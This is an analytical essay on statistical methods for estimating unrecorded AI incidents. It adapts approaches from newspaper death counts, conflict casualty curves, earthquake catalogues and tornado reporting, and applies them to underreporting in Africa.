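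Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses, such as formal investigations, than individual users do. A company that loses money can hire experts to find out why, while a user who receives dangerous advice may have only a screenshot of it.

People also have to know that AI was involved. Jiao and colleagues describe an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm. Armed police handcuffed the student. It was clear that an automated alert had started the incident, which also had an identifiable victim, a definite date and an official response. Most of what a reporter would need was available within hours.

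Mengesha and colleagues give an example from the opposite extreme. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes residents of certain postcodes. None of them can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody identifies the pattern.

Such a pattern is hard to see. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50,000 people from these postcodes apply for loans, and the model raises the rejection rate from 20% to 23%. It wrongly rejects 1,500 people, but 11,500 are rejected in total, and the lender would have turned down 87% of them anyway. No applicant can tell from one rejection letter whether the model made the difference. Finding the pattern would require the records of thousands of applicants, which usually only the lender has.

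A gradual harm to one person can also go unrecorded until something sudden happens. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old who formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The earlier conversations became news because of the death. If a child became just as dependent on a chatbot but only slept badly and lost touch with friends, reporters would have no comparable event to write about.

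Diffuse harms sometimes enter the databases, as the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic did. But if a whole class of harm is never recorded, its count is zero however many people it harmed, and no method that scales up from recorded incidents can estimate it.

### African incidents per person and per user

Africa is far from most large AI developers and from the outlets that the AIID has relied on most. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that African countries supplied about 4.2% of the AIID's incidents and 1.3% of AIM's between February 2020 and July 2026. These shares give roughly 60 African incidents in the AIID and 120 in AIM when applied to the databases' totals in spring 2026, so AIM appears to have more despite its lower percentage, although the periods do not match exactly.

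Most recorded African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other information harms. Iradukunda suggests these are easier to discover than harms inside institutions, because few organizations in Africa monitor AI. AIID editors also scan African news sources and fact-checking services. This may help explain the AIID's higher African share and the number of deepfakes, since fact-checkers look for false videos rather than faulty credit scores.

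More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, about 18% of the world's population. To compare the continent with the rest of the world, let s be Africa's share of the recorded incidents and e its share of exposure to AI. Africa's recorded rate, as a fraction of the rate elsewhere, is then

R = [s / (1 − s)] / [e / (1 − e)].

If exposure is measured by population, the AIID's figure is (0.042 / 0.958) / (0.18 / 0.82), or 0.20, and AIM's is (0.013 / 0.987) / (0.18 / 0.82), or 0.06. Africa's recorded rate per person is therefore about one-fifth of the rest of the world's in the AIID and about one-seventeenth in AIM.

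Population is a poor measure of exposure, however, because AI use varies so much between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and most African countries were below the Global South figure. TechCentral, citing the same data, reports rates of 23.1% in South Africa, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, and below 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

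These figures suggest that about 10% of working-age Africans use generative AI. Because Africa's population is young, it has around 16% of the world's working-age people, somewhat less than its share of the total population. Its share of AI users is then 16% × 10 / 17.8, or 9%. The table repeats the calculation with a higher and a lower guess.

| Measure of exposure | Africa's share | AIID rate relative to the rest of the world | AIM rate relative to the rest of the world |
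|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 18% | 20% | 6% |
| AI users, if 13% of working-age Africans use AI | 11.7% | 33% | 10% |
| AI users, if 10% do | 9.0% | 44% | 13% |
| AI users, if 8% do | 7.2% | 57% | 17% |

Counting AI users instead of people roughly halves the gap. If AI users everywhere suffered incidents at the same rate, an incident in Africa would be 44% as likely as one elsewhere to enter the AIID, and 13% as likely to enter AIM. Estimating the number of missing incidents from these relative probabilities also requires assuming how complete the record is elsewhere.

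The number of users also doesn't measure how much each of them uses AI. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, ChatGPT visits per internet user were 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones in May 2025, partly because some countries prefer other chatbots. If the average African user used AI half as much as users elsewhere, the 44% would rise to 89%, and most of the AIID's gap would disappear. AIM's figure would still be only 27%.

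The estimates of AI use are uncertain. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, notes that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. Microsoft instead observes activity mainly on Windows desktops and tablets and adjusts for mobile use, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Countries with too little data receive their region's average, which is why several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. The figures can support a rough continental total, but they are much less useful for testing whether a country such as Chad has fewer recorded incidents than expected from its AI use.

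Sources can disagree about whether a country's AI use is high or low. *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use* (Chauque, 2026) reports on a ranking that puts Kenya first, but Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is less than half of Microsoft's world average. The article also reports that 4.02 billion adults worldwide use some form of AI at least once a month. That is far more than Microsoft's percentage implies, probably because "some form of AI" includes much more than chatbots.

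Chatbot use is also the wrong measure of exposure for many incidents. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates who had never used it. For deepfakes and scams, which make up most of Africa's recorded incidents, the number of people online would be a better measure. For facial recognition, it might be the number of searches police run. Microsoft's data covers neither, so the per-user figures apply most directly to harms from chatbots.

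AI use may also be more dangerous in some places. Iradukunda cites research showing that models tend to be less safe, and more likely to help with fraud or bomb-making, in languages with little training data, including many African ones. English-speaking contributors are less likely to read about harms in those languages. If each African user were involved in twice as many incidents as a user elsewhere, an African incident would be 22% as likely to enter the AIID as one elsewhere, about the same as the per-person figure.

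## Estimating missing events from the spread of severities

Comparing Africa with the rest of the world produced only relative probabilities. The spread of severities may give an absolute number of missing events, because an analyst can fit a curve to the large events and extend it to the small ones.

### Deaths in four newspapers

*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) applied this idea to the online archives of the *New York Times* and three Italian newspapers, *Corriere della Sera*, *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. The archives contain about 42 million entries, the oldest from the 1850s. A program searched them for "killed" or the Italian plural "morti" and found 1.1 million articles. It then looked for a place name and for a number close to the keyword in the headline or excerpt. About 112,000 articles had a usable number, and 67,500 of those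 also had a place.

Casolino counted the articles that gave each number of deaths, k, from 2 upwards. In all four newspapers the counts roughly follow a power law,

N(k) = A × k^(−γ).

Here N(k) is the number of articles reporting k deaths, A sets the overall level, and the exponent γ determines how quickly N(k) falls as k rises. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −γ. The exponents ranged from 1.42 for *La Repubblica* to 1.61 for *Corriere della Sera*. An exponent of 1.5 means that articles reporting 20 deaths are about 32 times as common as articles reporting 200.

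For foreign events the line bends, with fewer articles about small death tolls than the rest of the line would suggest. Casolino therefore fitted one power law to articles with 2 to 10 deaths and another to those with more than 10. Extending the upper curve down to 2 gives an expected number of small-event articles, E. If N_L is the number that the newspaper printed, the gap is

M = (N_L − E) / N_L.

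M is easy to misread because it divides by the number of articles printed, not the number expected. The share of expected articles that appeared is N_L / E = 1 / (1 − M). The *New York Times* has an M of −98% for foreign deaths, which means that about half of the expected articles appeared (1 / 1.98), not that 98% are missing. For *Corriere della Sera*, an M of −122% means that about 45% appeared.

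| Newspaper | M, foreign | Printed as a share of expected, foreign | M, domestic | Printed as a share of expected, domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | −98% | 51% | +4% | 104% |
| *Corriere della Sera* | −122% | 45% | +71% | 345% |
| *La Repubblica* | −91% | 52% | +16% | 119% |
| *La Stampa* | −94% | 52% | +47% | 189% |

The formula also has a smaller problem. As written, it compares a count at the whole numbers from 2 to 10 with the area under a smooth curve between 2 and 10, which is smaller than the corresponding sum. A complete record would therefore have an M of about +21% to +25% rather than zero. If Casolino calculated M this way, the foreign shares are closer to 39% for the *New York Times* and 35% for *Corriere della Sera*, and the +4% for American domestic news indicates a shortage of about a fifth.

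For each country with at least 30 entries in a newspaper, Casolino also divided the number of articles reporting more than ten deaths by the number reporting two to ten. This ratio rose with the country's distance from Washington or Rome, by 2.7% per 1,000 km for the *New York Times* and by 11% to 17% for the Italian papers. The increase was steeper within Europe for the Italian papers (30% to 40%) and within the Americas for the *New York Times* (12%). In Burdach's Munich newspaper, the minimum number of victims needed for a report also rose with distance.

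The ratio could also rise because distant countries really do have more wars and major disasters relative to small accidents. The 30-entry minimum excludes the countries a newspaper covers least, where most events are likely to be missing.

### Censorship in Fascist Italy

For the Fascist period, Casolino compared coverage with that of earlier and later years instead of using the severity curve. The government told newspapers to keep crime reports to a few lines and to ignore suicides. Among *Corriere della Sera*'s articles about deaths with a known location, the share about domestic deaths fell from 56% in 1922 to 12% in 1936, then rose to 60% in 1946. Casolino interpolated between 1922 and 1946 to estimate how many domestic articles would have appeared without censorship.

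By this estimate, *Corriere della Sera* left out about 2,800 articles about domestic events with two or more deaths, and *La Stampa* about 2,900. For each newspaper, the missing articles equal 75% of those printed, or 43% of printed and missing articles combined (75 out of 175). But the study's abstract gives the share of domestic deaths and suicides that went unreported as about 75%.

As shares of the total, the other estimates vary widely. For events with one death, about 17% of the articles were missing from *Corriere della Sera* and 38% from *La Stampa*. For suicides, the figures were 74% and 52%. Only the 74% figure is close to the number in the abstract.

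The interpolation also assumes that the domestic share would have changed smoothly without censorship. But Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and civil war broke out in Spain in 1936, and reports of deaths in those wars would have reduced the domestic share even in a free press. The suicide estimates avoid this problem because they do not depend on the number of foreign deaths.

Casolino found further evidence of interference in the final digits of the death tolls. Newspapers usually round, so too many numbers end in 0 and, in the Italian papers, also in 5. This excess disappears in domestic reports from the Fascist years but remains in foreign reports from the same years. This suggests that editors treated domestic deaths differently, though it doesn't show how many they left out.

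### Selection that leaves no bend

The severity method finds missing events by looking for a bend in the curve, but Casolino's own account of how news is made suggests there may not be one. In that account, the chance that an event kills k people falls as a power of k, and the chance that editors select it rises as a power of k. The product of two power laws is another power law, so if selection works this way at every size, the record will follow a straight line however many events are missing.

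Suppose the true number of events with k deaths is 1,000,000 × k^(−2), and the chance that an event is reported is √(k / 1,000) up to 1,000 deaths and 1 above that. Up to 1,000 deaths, the number of reported events then falls as k^(−1.5).

| Deaths, k | Events that occurred | Chance of a report | Events reported | Expected from the reported curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 4.5% | 11,180 | 11,180 |
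| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 32% | 32 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

More than 95% of the events with two deaths are missing from the record, and across all sizes only 50,000 of about 645,000 events were reported. An analyst would still conclude that the record is complete, because the last two columns agree perfectly. The line bends at 1,000 deaths, but only 2% of the reported events are larger than that. A database of 500 entries would have about ten of them, too few to show the change in slope.

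The fitted exponent gives only the difference between the two powers. An exponent of 1.5 could come from a true exponent of 2 with selection rising as k^0.5, from a true exponent of 2.5 with selection rising as k, or from a true exponent of 1.5 with no selection at all. Choosing between these requires information about the true curve from another source.

As a rough comparison, *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) reports exponents of around 2.5 for deaths in individual events within wars. The newspapers' exponents are much lower, which may mean that editors still favour deadlier events well above ten deaths, where Casolino's method assumes full coverage. The difference could also arise because newspapers report accidents and epidemics too, and because many articles with more than 1,000 deaths summarize a whole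 war or a year of road accidents. For total deaths in whole wars, the paper gives exponents of 1.5 to 1.7, close to the newspapers' values.

The spread of severities also can't be used to detect losses that affect all sizes equally, as in the earlier example of reporters who hear of only 40% of attacks. In an analysis of historical wars, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that removing 30% of the events at random did not significantly change the results for the largest wars. Casolino removed up to half of the articles in a similar test, and the exponent hardly changed. The exponent can therefore be estimated despite such losses, but it can't be used to estimate how many events are missing.

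### More small events than the curve allows

The domestic results are a useful test because Italian newspapers presumably hear of most fatal accidents in Italy. *Corriere della Sera* printed about 3.4 times as many small-event articles as the extended curve predicts. Casolino attributes this partly to the newspaper's large local news section. Since no newspaper can report more events than occur, good local coverage could explain why few small events are missing, but not why there is a surplus.

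One possible explanation is that the assumed curve is wrong. Car crashes that kill two or three people are common, but car crashes don't kill 200. The true number of small domestic events may therefore rise faster as severity falls than a curve fitted to larger events predicts. If that curve predicts small events poorly in Italy, there is little reason to trust it abroad.

The other explanation is that Casolino counted articles rather than events. He removed articles with identical titles, text and dates but kept different reports about the same event. Large disasters generate many follow-up articles. In Cai and colleagues' data, ten disasters accounted for more than half of the coverage. If foreign events with more than ten deaths get twice as many articles each as smaller ones, the extended curve will be twice as high as it should be. A complete record would then appear to be missing half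 of its small events, which is about what Casolino found.

The fits are also poor. A standard measure of fit, chi-squared per degree of freedom, should be near 1 if the deviations from the curve are only random noise. For the two-part fits, it ranges from about 20 to 200. Rounding probably explains some of the poor fit. Between 40% and 46% of the larger death tolls in the Italian papers end in 0 or 5, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When a reporter rounds 12 deaths down to 10, the article also moves from the upper group to the lower one.

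### Counting battles instead of articles

Historians of the American Indian Wars have lists of individual engagements, so they avoid the problem of repeated articles. Friedman (2014), in *Using Power Laws to Estimate Conflict Size*, combined six such sources covering 1776 to 1890. They contained 1,297 engagements with recorded Native American casualties, meaning people killed, captured or mortally wounded. An algorithm chose 20 casualties as the point above which a power law fitted best, and estimated an exponent of 2.21. Friedman then extended the curve down to one casualty.

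| Native American casualties in the engagement | Engagements recorded | Engagements projected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 12,111 |
| 2 | 138 | 2,618 |
| 3 | 107 | 1,068 |
| 10 | 48 | 75 |
| All sizes | 1,297 | 17,976 |

The record would therefore contain only 7% of the engagements. More than 70% of the missing ones had a single casualty, far fewer than the engagements used to fit the curve.

Friedman tested whether the power law holds for small events on nearly complete records of American deaths in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. When grouped by incident, these deaths followed a power law down to incidents with one death, and the method correctly projected that none were missing. This supports the assumption much better than anything Casolino has for newspaper articles, although it comes from the losses of one modern army.

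The estimate still depends on the choice of curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fitted the large engagements about as well as the power law but gave a total of 36,892 casualties instead of 53,361. Friedman regards this 31% difference as modest compared with the disagreements over other wars. But the sources already record 25,643 casualties, so the estimate of missing casualties falls by about 60%, from about 27,700 to 11,200. Small engagements add few casualties each, so an estimate of the number of missing engagements probably depends even more on the curve.

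Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war*, reanalysed the data without choosing a cut-off. The model gives an engagement with w casualties a recording probability of

p(w) = 1 − exp[−λ − μ(w − 1)],

where λ determines the chance of recording an engagement with one casualty and μ determines how fast that chance rises. The model estimates these together with the exponent, and also allows for miscounting and rounding. It gives a single-casualty engagement a 1% chance of being on record if the casualty was Native American and a 46% chance if the casualty was on the US side. Recording becomes 95% likely at 57 Native American casualties but at only 10 US casualties. The estimated total of 20,551 engagements with Native American casualties is fairly close to Friedman's.

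Gillespie tried two other formulas for the recording probability and reached similar conclusions. In all three, however, the probability approaches certainty quickly as casualties rise. None allows the slow power-law increase that would leave the curve straight, so their agreement does not rule out such an increase. When Gillespie replaced the power law with a lognormal distribution, the median estimate of Native American casualties jumped from 66,000 to about a million. Gillespie attributes the jump to the weak starting assumptions used for the lognormal model. Even so, switching to a lognormal raised Gillespie's estimate but lowered Friedman's.

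Errors in the recorded sizes can also distort the curve. Some entries in conflict databases combine many events, such as a month's deliveries of bodies to a morgue in Baghdad. Spagat and colleagues found that 36% of the entries for Angola's civil war in one widely used dataset were composites. Removing them raised the p-value for the power law from 0.14 to 0.81, meaning there was less evidence against it. They also criticize ACLED for entering ten deaths when the true number is unknown, which creates an artificial spike at ten.

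The death tolls of recorded events may also be too low. For *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) asked people who code events for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program to estimate the true tolls. Their answers implied that the average true toll was about double the recorded one for events with one recorded death, and about 30% higher for those with 100. An analyst who uses the recorded tolls without correcting them will therefore put too many events in the smallest categories.

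### Why earthquakes are an easier case

Seismologists also miss small earthquakes, but they have a much better-tested curve for estimating how many. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater is 10^(a − bM), where a reflects how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. Lowering M by one therefore gives about ten times as many earthquakes. The magnitude of completeness is the smallest magnitude at which a catalogue contains practically every earthquake.

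Suppose a catalogue is complete for earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more and lists 100 of them. If b is 1, the region should have had 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more. If the catalogue lists 4,000 of these, it contains 40% of them. *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness* (2025) defines the probability of recording as this ratio, the recorded number divided by the number on the Gutenberg-Richter line.

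There are physical reasons to expect the line to continue below the catalogue's limit. *Constraints on the Size of the Smallest Triggering Earthquake* explains that the equation of motion for a continuous solid has no preferred scale, so small and large fractures should follow similar patterns. Recordings from deep boreholes support similar scaling down to about magnitude −1. *Statistical similarity between the compression of a porous material and earthquakes* (2012) reports that the law held over at least five powers of ten when porous glass was compressed in the laboratory. The law may still have a lower limit. After one earthquake in Japan, the smallest aftershocks had a magnitude of about −1.4, though the instruments could have detected much weaker ones.

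Seismologists can also search stored recordings for earthquakes they missed. Ross, Hauksson and colleagues expected the southern California catalogue to contain less than 10% of the activity that instruments had recorded (*Detecting millions of earthquakes in southern California with template matching*, 2018). They searched the recordings for signals resembling known earthquakes. The resulting catalogue, which Ross, Trugman and colleagues describe in *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California* (2019), has 1.81 million earthquakes, ten times as many as before. No archive of raw recordings exists for AI incidents that nobody noticed.

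Earthquake detection resembles the power-law selection that can make missing events invisible. Mignan (2018), in *Generalized Earthquake Frequency-Magnitude Distribution Described by Asymmetric Laplace Mixture Modelling*, models the chance of detection as an exponential function of magnitude, which makes it a power law in size because magnitude is logarithmic. The bend is still easy to see because the chance of detection falls about a thousandfold for each unit of magnitude below the threshold, while the number of earthquakes rises only tenfold. A catalogue therefore has about a hundredth as many earthquakes one magnitude below the threshold as at the threshold. Many catalogues also have plenty of earthquakes above the threshold. In the newspaper example, by contrast, selection changed slowly and few events were large enough to be certain of a report.

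Even with these advantages, the method needs a lot of data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Magnitude Completeness in Earthquake Catalogs*, tested nine ways of finding the threshold on simulated catalogues. The best one needed about 300 earthquakes above the threshold to be reliable. In another test, they combined areas whose thresholds ranged from magnitude 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Seven of the nine methods gave a threshold between about 1 and 2 for the combined catalogue, making it look much more complete than it was. An AI database that combines well-covered American incidents with poorly covered African ones could mislead an analyst in the same way.

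### Deaths, money and people affected by AI

No published study appears to have fitted a severity curve to an AI incident database, so there is no established exponent to start from. An analyst would first have to choose a measure of severity and count how many entries give a figure for it. Many will not, because a false arrest or a sexual deepfake can do serious harm without producing a number that is comparable across incidents. Labels such as "minor" and "severe" can't replace these numbers because they don't show how many times larger one event is than another, which the method requires.

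Deaths are the clearest measure of severity, and deadly incidents are relatively likely to make the news. But the fatal AI incidents that databases record, such as a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, often involve one death. If fatal incidents followed the exponent of 2.5 that is typical of conflict events, 75% would have one death and only 1.7% would have ten or more. It would then take nearly 18,000 fatal incidents to get 300 with at least ten deaths, and the merged collection from Allmendinger and colleagues has only 9,001 incidents of every kind. If the record were complete from three deaths upwards, the 300 incidents would need at least three deaths instead of ten, but getting them would still take about 2,400 fatal incidents, more than the AIID's entire collection.

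The figure of three hundred comes from earthquake simulations, and a rougher estimate might need fewer. The calculation still shows why deaths are a poor basis for extrapolation when nearly all the events are the same size. Casolino's fits start at two deaths, so they give no estimate for events with one death.

Financial losses vary more. Suppose a database lists 40 deepfake frauds with losses of at least $1 million, and an analyst assumes that it has captured all of them. For a power law with exponent γ, the number of frauds with losses of at least x is proportional to x^(−s), where s = γ − 1. The usual estimate of s is

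s = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

where n is 40, xᵢ is the loss in each fraud and x_min is $1 million. If s comes out at 0.7, the number of frauds with losses of $10,000 or more should be 40 × 100^0.7, or about 1,000. If the database has 150 of these, it contains 15%.

With only 40 large frauds, the standard error of s is about 0.7 / √40, or 0.11. Moving s up or down by that amount changes the estimate from 1,000 to between about 600 and 1,700, and the recorded share to between 25% and 9%. This range covers only random variation in the 40 losses. If companies keep half of their large frauds secret, and the size of the loss does not affect which half, the true number is 2,000 and the recorded share is 7.5%, but no one could detect this from the losses in the database.

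The number of people affected varies the most, from one person to millions. The assumption that the largest events are on record is hard to defend for this measure. The hypothetical credit-scoring model that wrongly rejected 1,500 applicants affected far more people than a false arrest, yet it is much less likely to become news.

Some entries, such as the AIID's entry based on an OpenAI statement about suicidal users, are composites of small incidents. A fit to the number of people affected would treat each composite as one enormous incident. As with the Angolan data, the analyst should remove composites before fitting.

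Combining different kinds of harm makes the curve unreliable even if the counts are accurate. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem for armed conflict, where a single fit averages over airstrikes and ground clashes, and over attacks on soldiers and civilians. The kinds of harm in an AI database differ much more. A car crash can harm only the people in and around the car, while a fault in software that many hospitals share could harm patients in all of them.

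Suppose that the number of incidents with exactly k deaths is 1,000 × k^(−3) for crashes involving automated cars and 100 × k^(−1.5) for hospital software failures. There are 125 crashes and 35 hospital failures with exactly two deaths, 160 in total. The very large incidents are almost all hospital failures. A curve fitted to those and extended to smaller incidents predicts 35 with two deaths, so a complete database seems to have more than four times as many as it should. If the database were missing 100 of the 125 crashes, it would still have 60 incidents where the curve predicts 35, and the analyst would see no shortage.

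This is true of any mixture of power laws with different exponents. The steepest dominates among small events and the flattest among large ones, so extending the curve fitted to large events predicts too few small events and hides missing ones. A similar mixture may explain the surplus in Italian domestic news. Pooling different periods can have the same effect, since the exponent for the *New York Times* fell to 1.21 during the American Civil War and 1.26 during the First World War.

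Fitting each kind of harm separately would avoid the problem but leave very little data for each fit. If the AIID's 1,460 incidents were spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, each kind would have 146 in total, less than half of the 300 that Wang and colleagues' best method needed above the threshold.

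## Estimating missing events from the fall-off with distance

Ecologists use the drop in sightings with distance to estimate how many animals they missed, a method called distance sampling. It requires only a location for each event, whereas fitting a curve to severities requires a number for the size of each harm, which many AI incidents lack. Meteorologists have adapted distance sampling to tornadoes, which are a closer parallel to AI incidents because tornado records depend on who happened to be nearby.

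### Counting animals from a line

In a typical survey, an observer travels along straight lines placed at random in the study area and notes how far each animal is from the line. The detection function, g(y), is the chance of seeing an animal at distance y. A common choice is the half-normal curve,

g(y) = exp(−y² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 on the line and falls smoothly on either side. The parameter σ sets how quickly it falls. The chance of seeing an animal is 61% at a distance of σ and 14% at 2σ.

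Because the lines are random, a strip 90 to 100 metres away should contain as many animals as a strip of the same width next to the line. If the observer sees fewer in the distant strip, the shortage consists of missed animals. The average detection probability out to a maximum distance w is

p = (1/w) ∫₀ʷ g(y) dy,

and the estimated number of animals within that distance is the number seen divided by p. If σ is 50 metres and w is 150 metres, p is 0.42, so an observer who sees 50 animals should conclude that there were about 120.

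This formula applies only to lines. An observer at a single point has more ground in the distant rings than in the near ones, so more of the animals are far away. With the same detection function, p drops to 0.22, and 50 sightings imply about 227 animals. In general, p is the average of g(y) over the distances of all the animals, seen and unseen (Marques, Thomas and colleagues, 2012, *Estimating animal population density using passive acoustics*). An analyst of AI incidents would likewise need to know how AI use is spread over near and distant places.

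One of the method's assumptions is that observers see every animal on the line itself. If they see only some of them, the estimate is too low by the same proportion. Observers often miss porpoises, for example, because porpoises spend much of their time under water. *Harbour Porpoise Abundance in Portugal over a 5-Year Period* cites aerial surveys in which observers detected only about 28% to 45% of the porpoises on the line. An analyst who assumed 100% when the true figure was 31% would estimate the population at less than a third of its true size.

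Distances must also be accurate. Random errors usually make the estimate too high, as does consistently underestimating distances. Animals shouldn't move towards or away from the observer before being seen. The lines must not follow roads, rivers or shorelines, because animals may gather near these or avoid them, and the analyst then no longer knows how many to expect at each distance.

Some animals are easier to see than others. Baer, Thomas and Buckland (2025), in *A foundation for the distance sampling methodology*, proved that these differences do not bias the estimate if the survey lines are random and observers see every animal on them. This result would be useful for AI incidents, which range from conspicuous deepfakes to obscure credit-scoring errors. However, it requires a complete record of the nearest incidents of every kind, and a faulty credit score can go unnoticed even on the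 same street as a newspaper office. Journalists are also not spread at random, as the lines must be. They cluster in large cities, where people probably use more AI too.

### Tornadoes near towns and in open country

Instruments rarely measure a tornado directly, so the US record depends mostly on witnesses and on damage to buildings and trees. Anderson, Wikle and colleagues (2005), in *Population Influences on Tornado Reports in the United States*, noticed the similarity to animal surveys and replaced distance with the inverse of population density. In their model, the chance that a tornado is reported is

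p = exp(−θ / x),

where x is the number of people per square mile and θ determines how quickly reporting drops in emptier places. They assumed that neighbouring counties have equally many tornadoes for their area. The table gives their results for five of the 19 counties in and around Oklahoma City, using reports from 1953 to 2001.

| County | People per square mile | Tornadoes reported | Tornadoes estimated | Share reported |
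|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 788 | 74 | 74 | 99% |
| Payne | 84 | 38 | 42 | 90% |
| Grady | 34 | 52 | 68 | 76% |
| Blaine | 13 | 33 | 62 | 53% |
| Major | 8 | 30 | 71 | 42% |

The estimate for Major County has a 95% range of 55 to 90. The 99% for Oklahoma County comes mostly from the formula, in which p approaches 1 as population density rises. If witnesses in the city also missed a third of the tornadoes, the model could not detect this, and all five estimates would be too low.

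In *The decreasing population bias in tornado reports over the central Plains*, Elsner, Michaels and colleagues (2013) compared the density of tornado reports near towns with the density in open country, so they did not have to assume that the record was complete anywhere. They took May and June tornadoes since 1950 in a region centred on Russell, Kansas, and calculated how the density of reports changed with distance from the nearest town of more than 1,000 people. On average, the density was about 70% higher near towns (81% in one version of the analysis). The excess shrank from 149% in 1961–1970 to 12% in 2002–2011, when it was too small to distinguish from chance. An increase in storm chasers, who drive out to find tornadoes, may partly explain the decline.

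A 70% excess means that open country had 59% as many reports per square kilometre as the towns. If people near towns reported every tornado, 41% of those in open country went unreported. If they reported only half, about 71% went unreported. Likewise, the disappearance of the gap shows only that reporting rates had become equal. Towns and countryside could both still have missed 40% of their tornadoes.

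To estimate the total number of events, an analyst has to choose a reference zone where the record is assumed to be complete. In *Quantifying Rural Reporting Biases in the SPC Tornado Database*, Potvin, Broyles and colleagues used the areas around cities of at least 100,000 people and around weather forecast offices. They divided the map into cells 10 km wide and compared each cell's count with the count around the nearest such city or office. This preliminary analysis suggested that 44% of tornadoes between 1975 and 2014 went unreported. The estimated share fell from 51% in the first half of the period to 38% in the second.

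*A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019), by the same researchers, presents a fuller model of the central United States. In this model, the expected number of reports in a cell is the true frequency of tornadoes multiplied by the reporting rate. The reporting rate is 100% in cells with more than about 100 people per square kilometre and falls exponentially towards a lower limit as population density decreases. The true frequency can vary between regions, so the model does not automatically attribute a shortage of reports in a region with few storms to under-reporting.

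By this model, people reported about 45% of the tornadoes between 1975 and 2016. The rate was over 90% within 5 km of a city of 100,000 or more, but under 70% at 20 to 25 km. Population density predicted the number of reports better than roads, hills, tree cover or distance from a city did. It may therefore be a better measure of remoteness than distance.

### How the reference zone sets the total

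Potvin and colleagues chose 100 people per square kilometre because the number of reports per cell rose with population density up to roughly that level and then stopped rising, as it would if almost every tornado there had a witness. This is only indirect evidence, because counts would also stop rising at 80% of the true total if the remaining 20% were tornadoes that people miss everywhere, such as brief ones at night.

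The data could not determine the lower limit on the reporting rate either, because the model predicted the recorded counts about equally well with limits of 20%, 25% and 30%. The researchers chose 30% because the sparsely populated west of the study area has many storm chasers and long views over flat land. With 20%, the model placed the region of most frequent tornadoes noticeably further west.

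*Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency*, by Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, describes a later version in which the model estimated both the threshold and the lower limit. The estimated reporting rate for 1975–2018 was again 45%, with a 90% range of 42% to 48%. The database averages 680 tornadoes a year for the area, and the model put the true number at about 1,540. But when one variant allowed the effect of population density to change over time, the threshold rose to nearly 10,000 people per square kilometre and the reporting rate fell to 21%, which would imply more than 3,200 tornadoes a year. When the researchers fixed the threshold at 100 again, the rate returned to 44%.

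The narrow range of 42% to 48% therefore holds only if the reference zone is roughly the right size. Canadian studies had put the threshold at only 6 or 7 people per square kilometre. Potvin and colleagues see no obvious reason why reporting should be so much better in Canada and suspect that those studies' models failed to separate low reporting from low tornado frequency.

The choice of reference may also explain a disagreement about recent years. Elsner and colleagues found almost no gap between town and country in 2002–2011, while Potvin and colleagues estimate that nearly half of all tornadoes went unreported in the last 10 to 15 years of their data. A town of 1,500 people on the Plains might be a poor reference if its residents miss nearly as many tornadoes as the farmers around it. The two study areas also differ, and Potvin and colleagues acknowledge their model probably overcorrects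 in the Great Plains, where storm chasers are common.

Time trends have the same ambiguity. In the later study, the reporting rate roughly doubled between 1975 and 2018, while the true number of tornadoes had no significant trend. When the researchers moved one time-dependent term from the reporting rate to the true frequency, the model predicted the same reports but implied that tornadoes themselves had nearly doubled.

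### Four bands of AI use

The simplest version of the method for AI incidents groups places into bands by how remote they are from the people who record incidents. Suppose four bands have equal amounts of AI use, and a database has 75 incidents: 40 from the nearest band, then 20, 10 and 5 from increasingly remote ones. If AI use is equally harmful everywhere, each band should have had the same number of incidents.

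If the database has every incident in the nearest band, each band had 40 incidents and the total was 160, so 53% are unrecorded. If it has only a quarter of the incidents in the nearest band, each band had 160 and the total was 640, so 88% are unrecorded.

| Share of the nearest band's incidents in the database | Incidents in each band | Total incidents | Unrecorded fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 160 | 53% |
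| 50% | 80 | 320 | 77% |
| 25% | 160 | 640 | 88% |
| 10% | 400 | 1,600 | 95% |

In every row, an incident in the farthest band is one-eighth as likely to enter the database as one in the nearest. The fall-off measures this relative loss, but the total depends on how complete the nearest band is. More generally,

N = n₁ / (e₁ × p₁),

where n₁ is the number of recorded incidents in the nearest band, e₁ is that band's share of all AI use, and p₁ is its recording probability.

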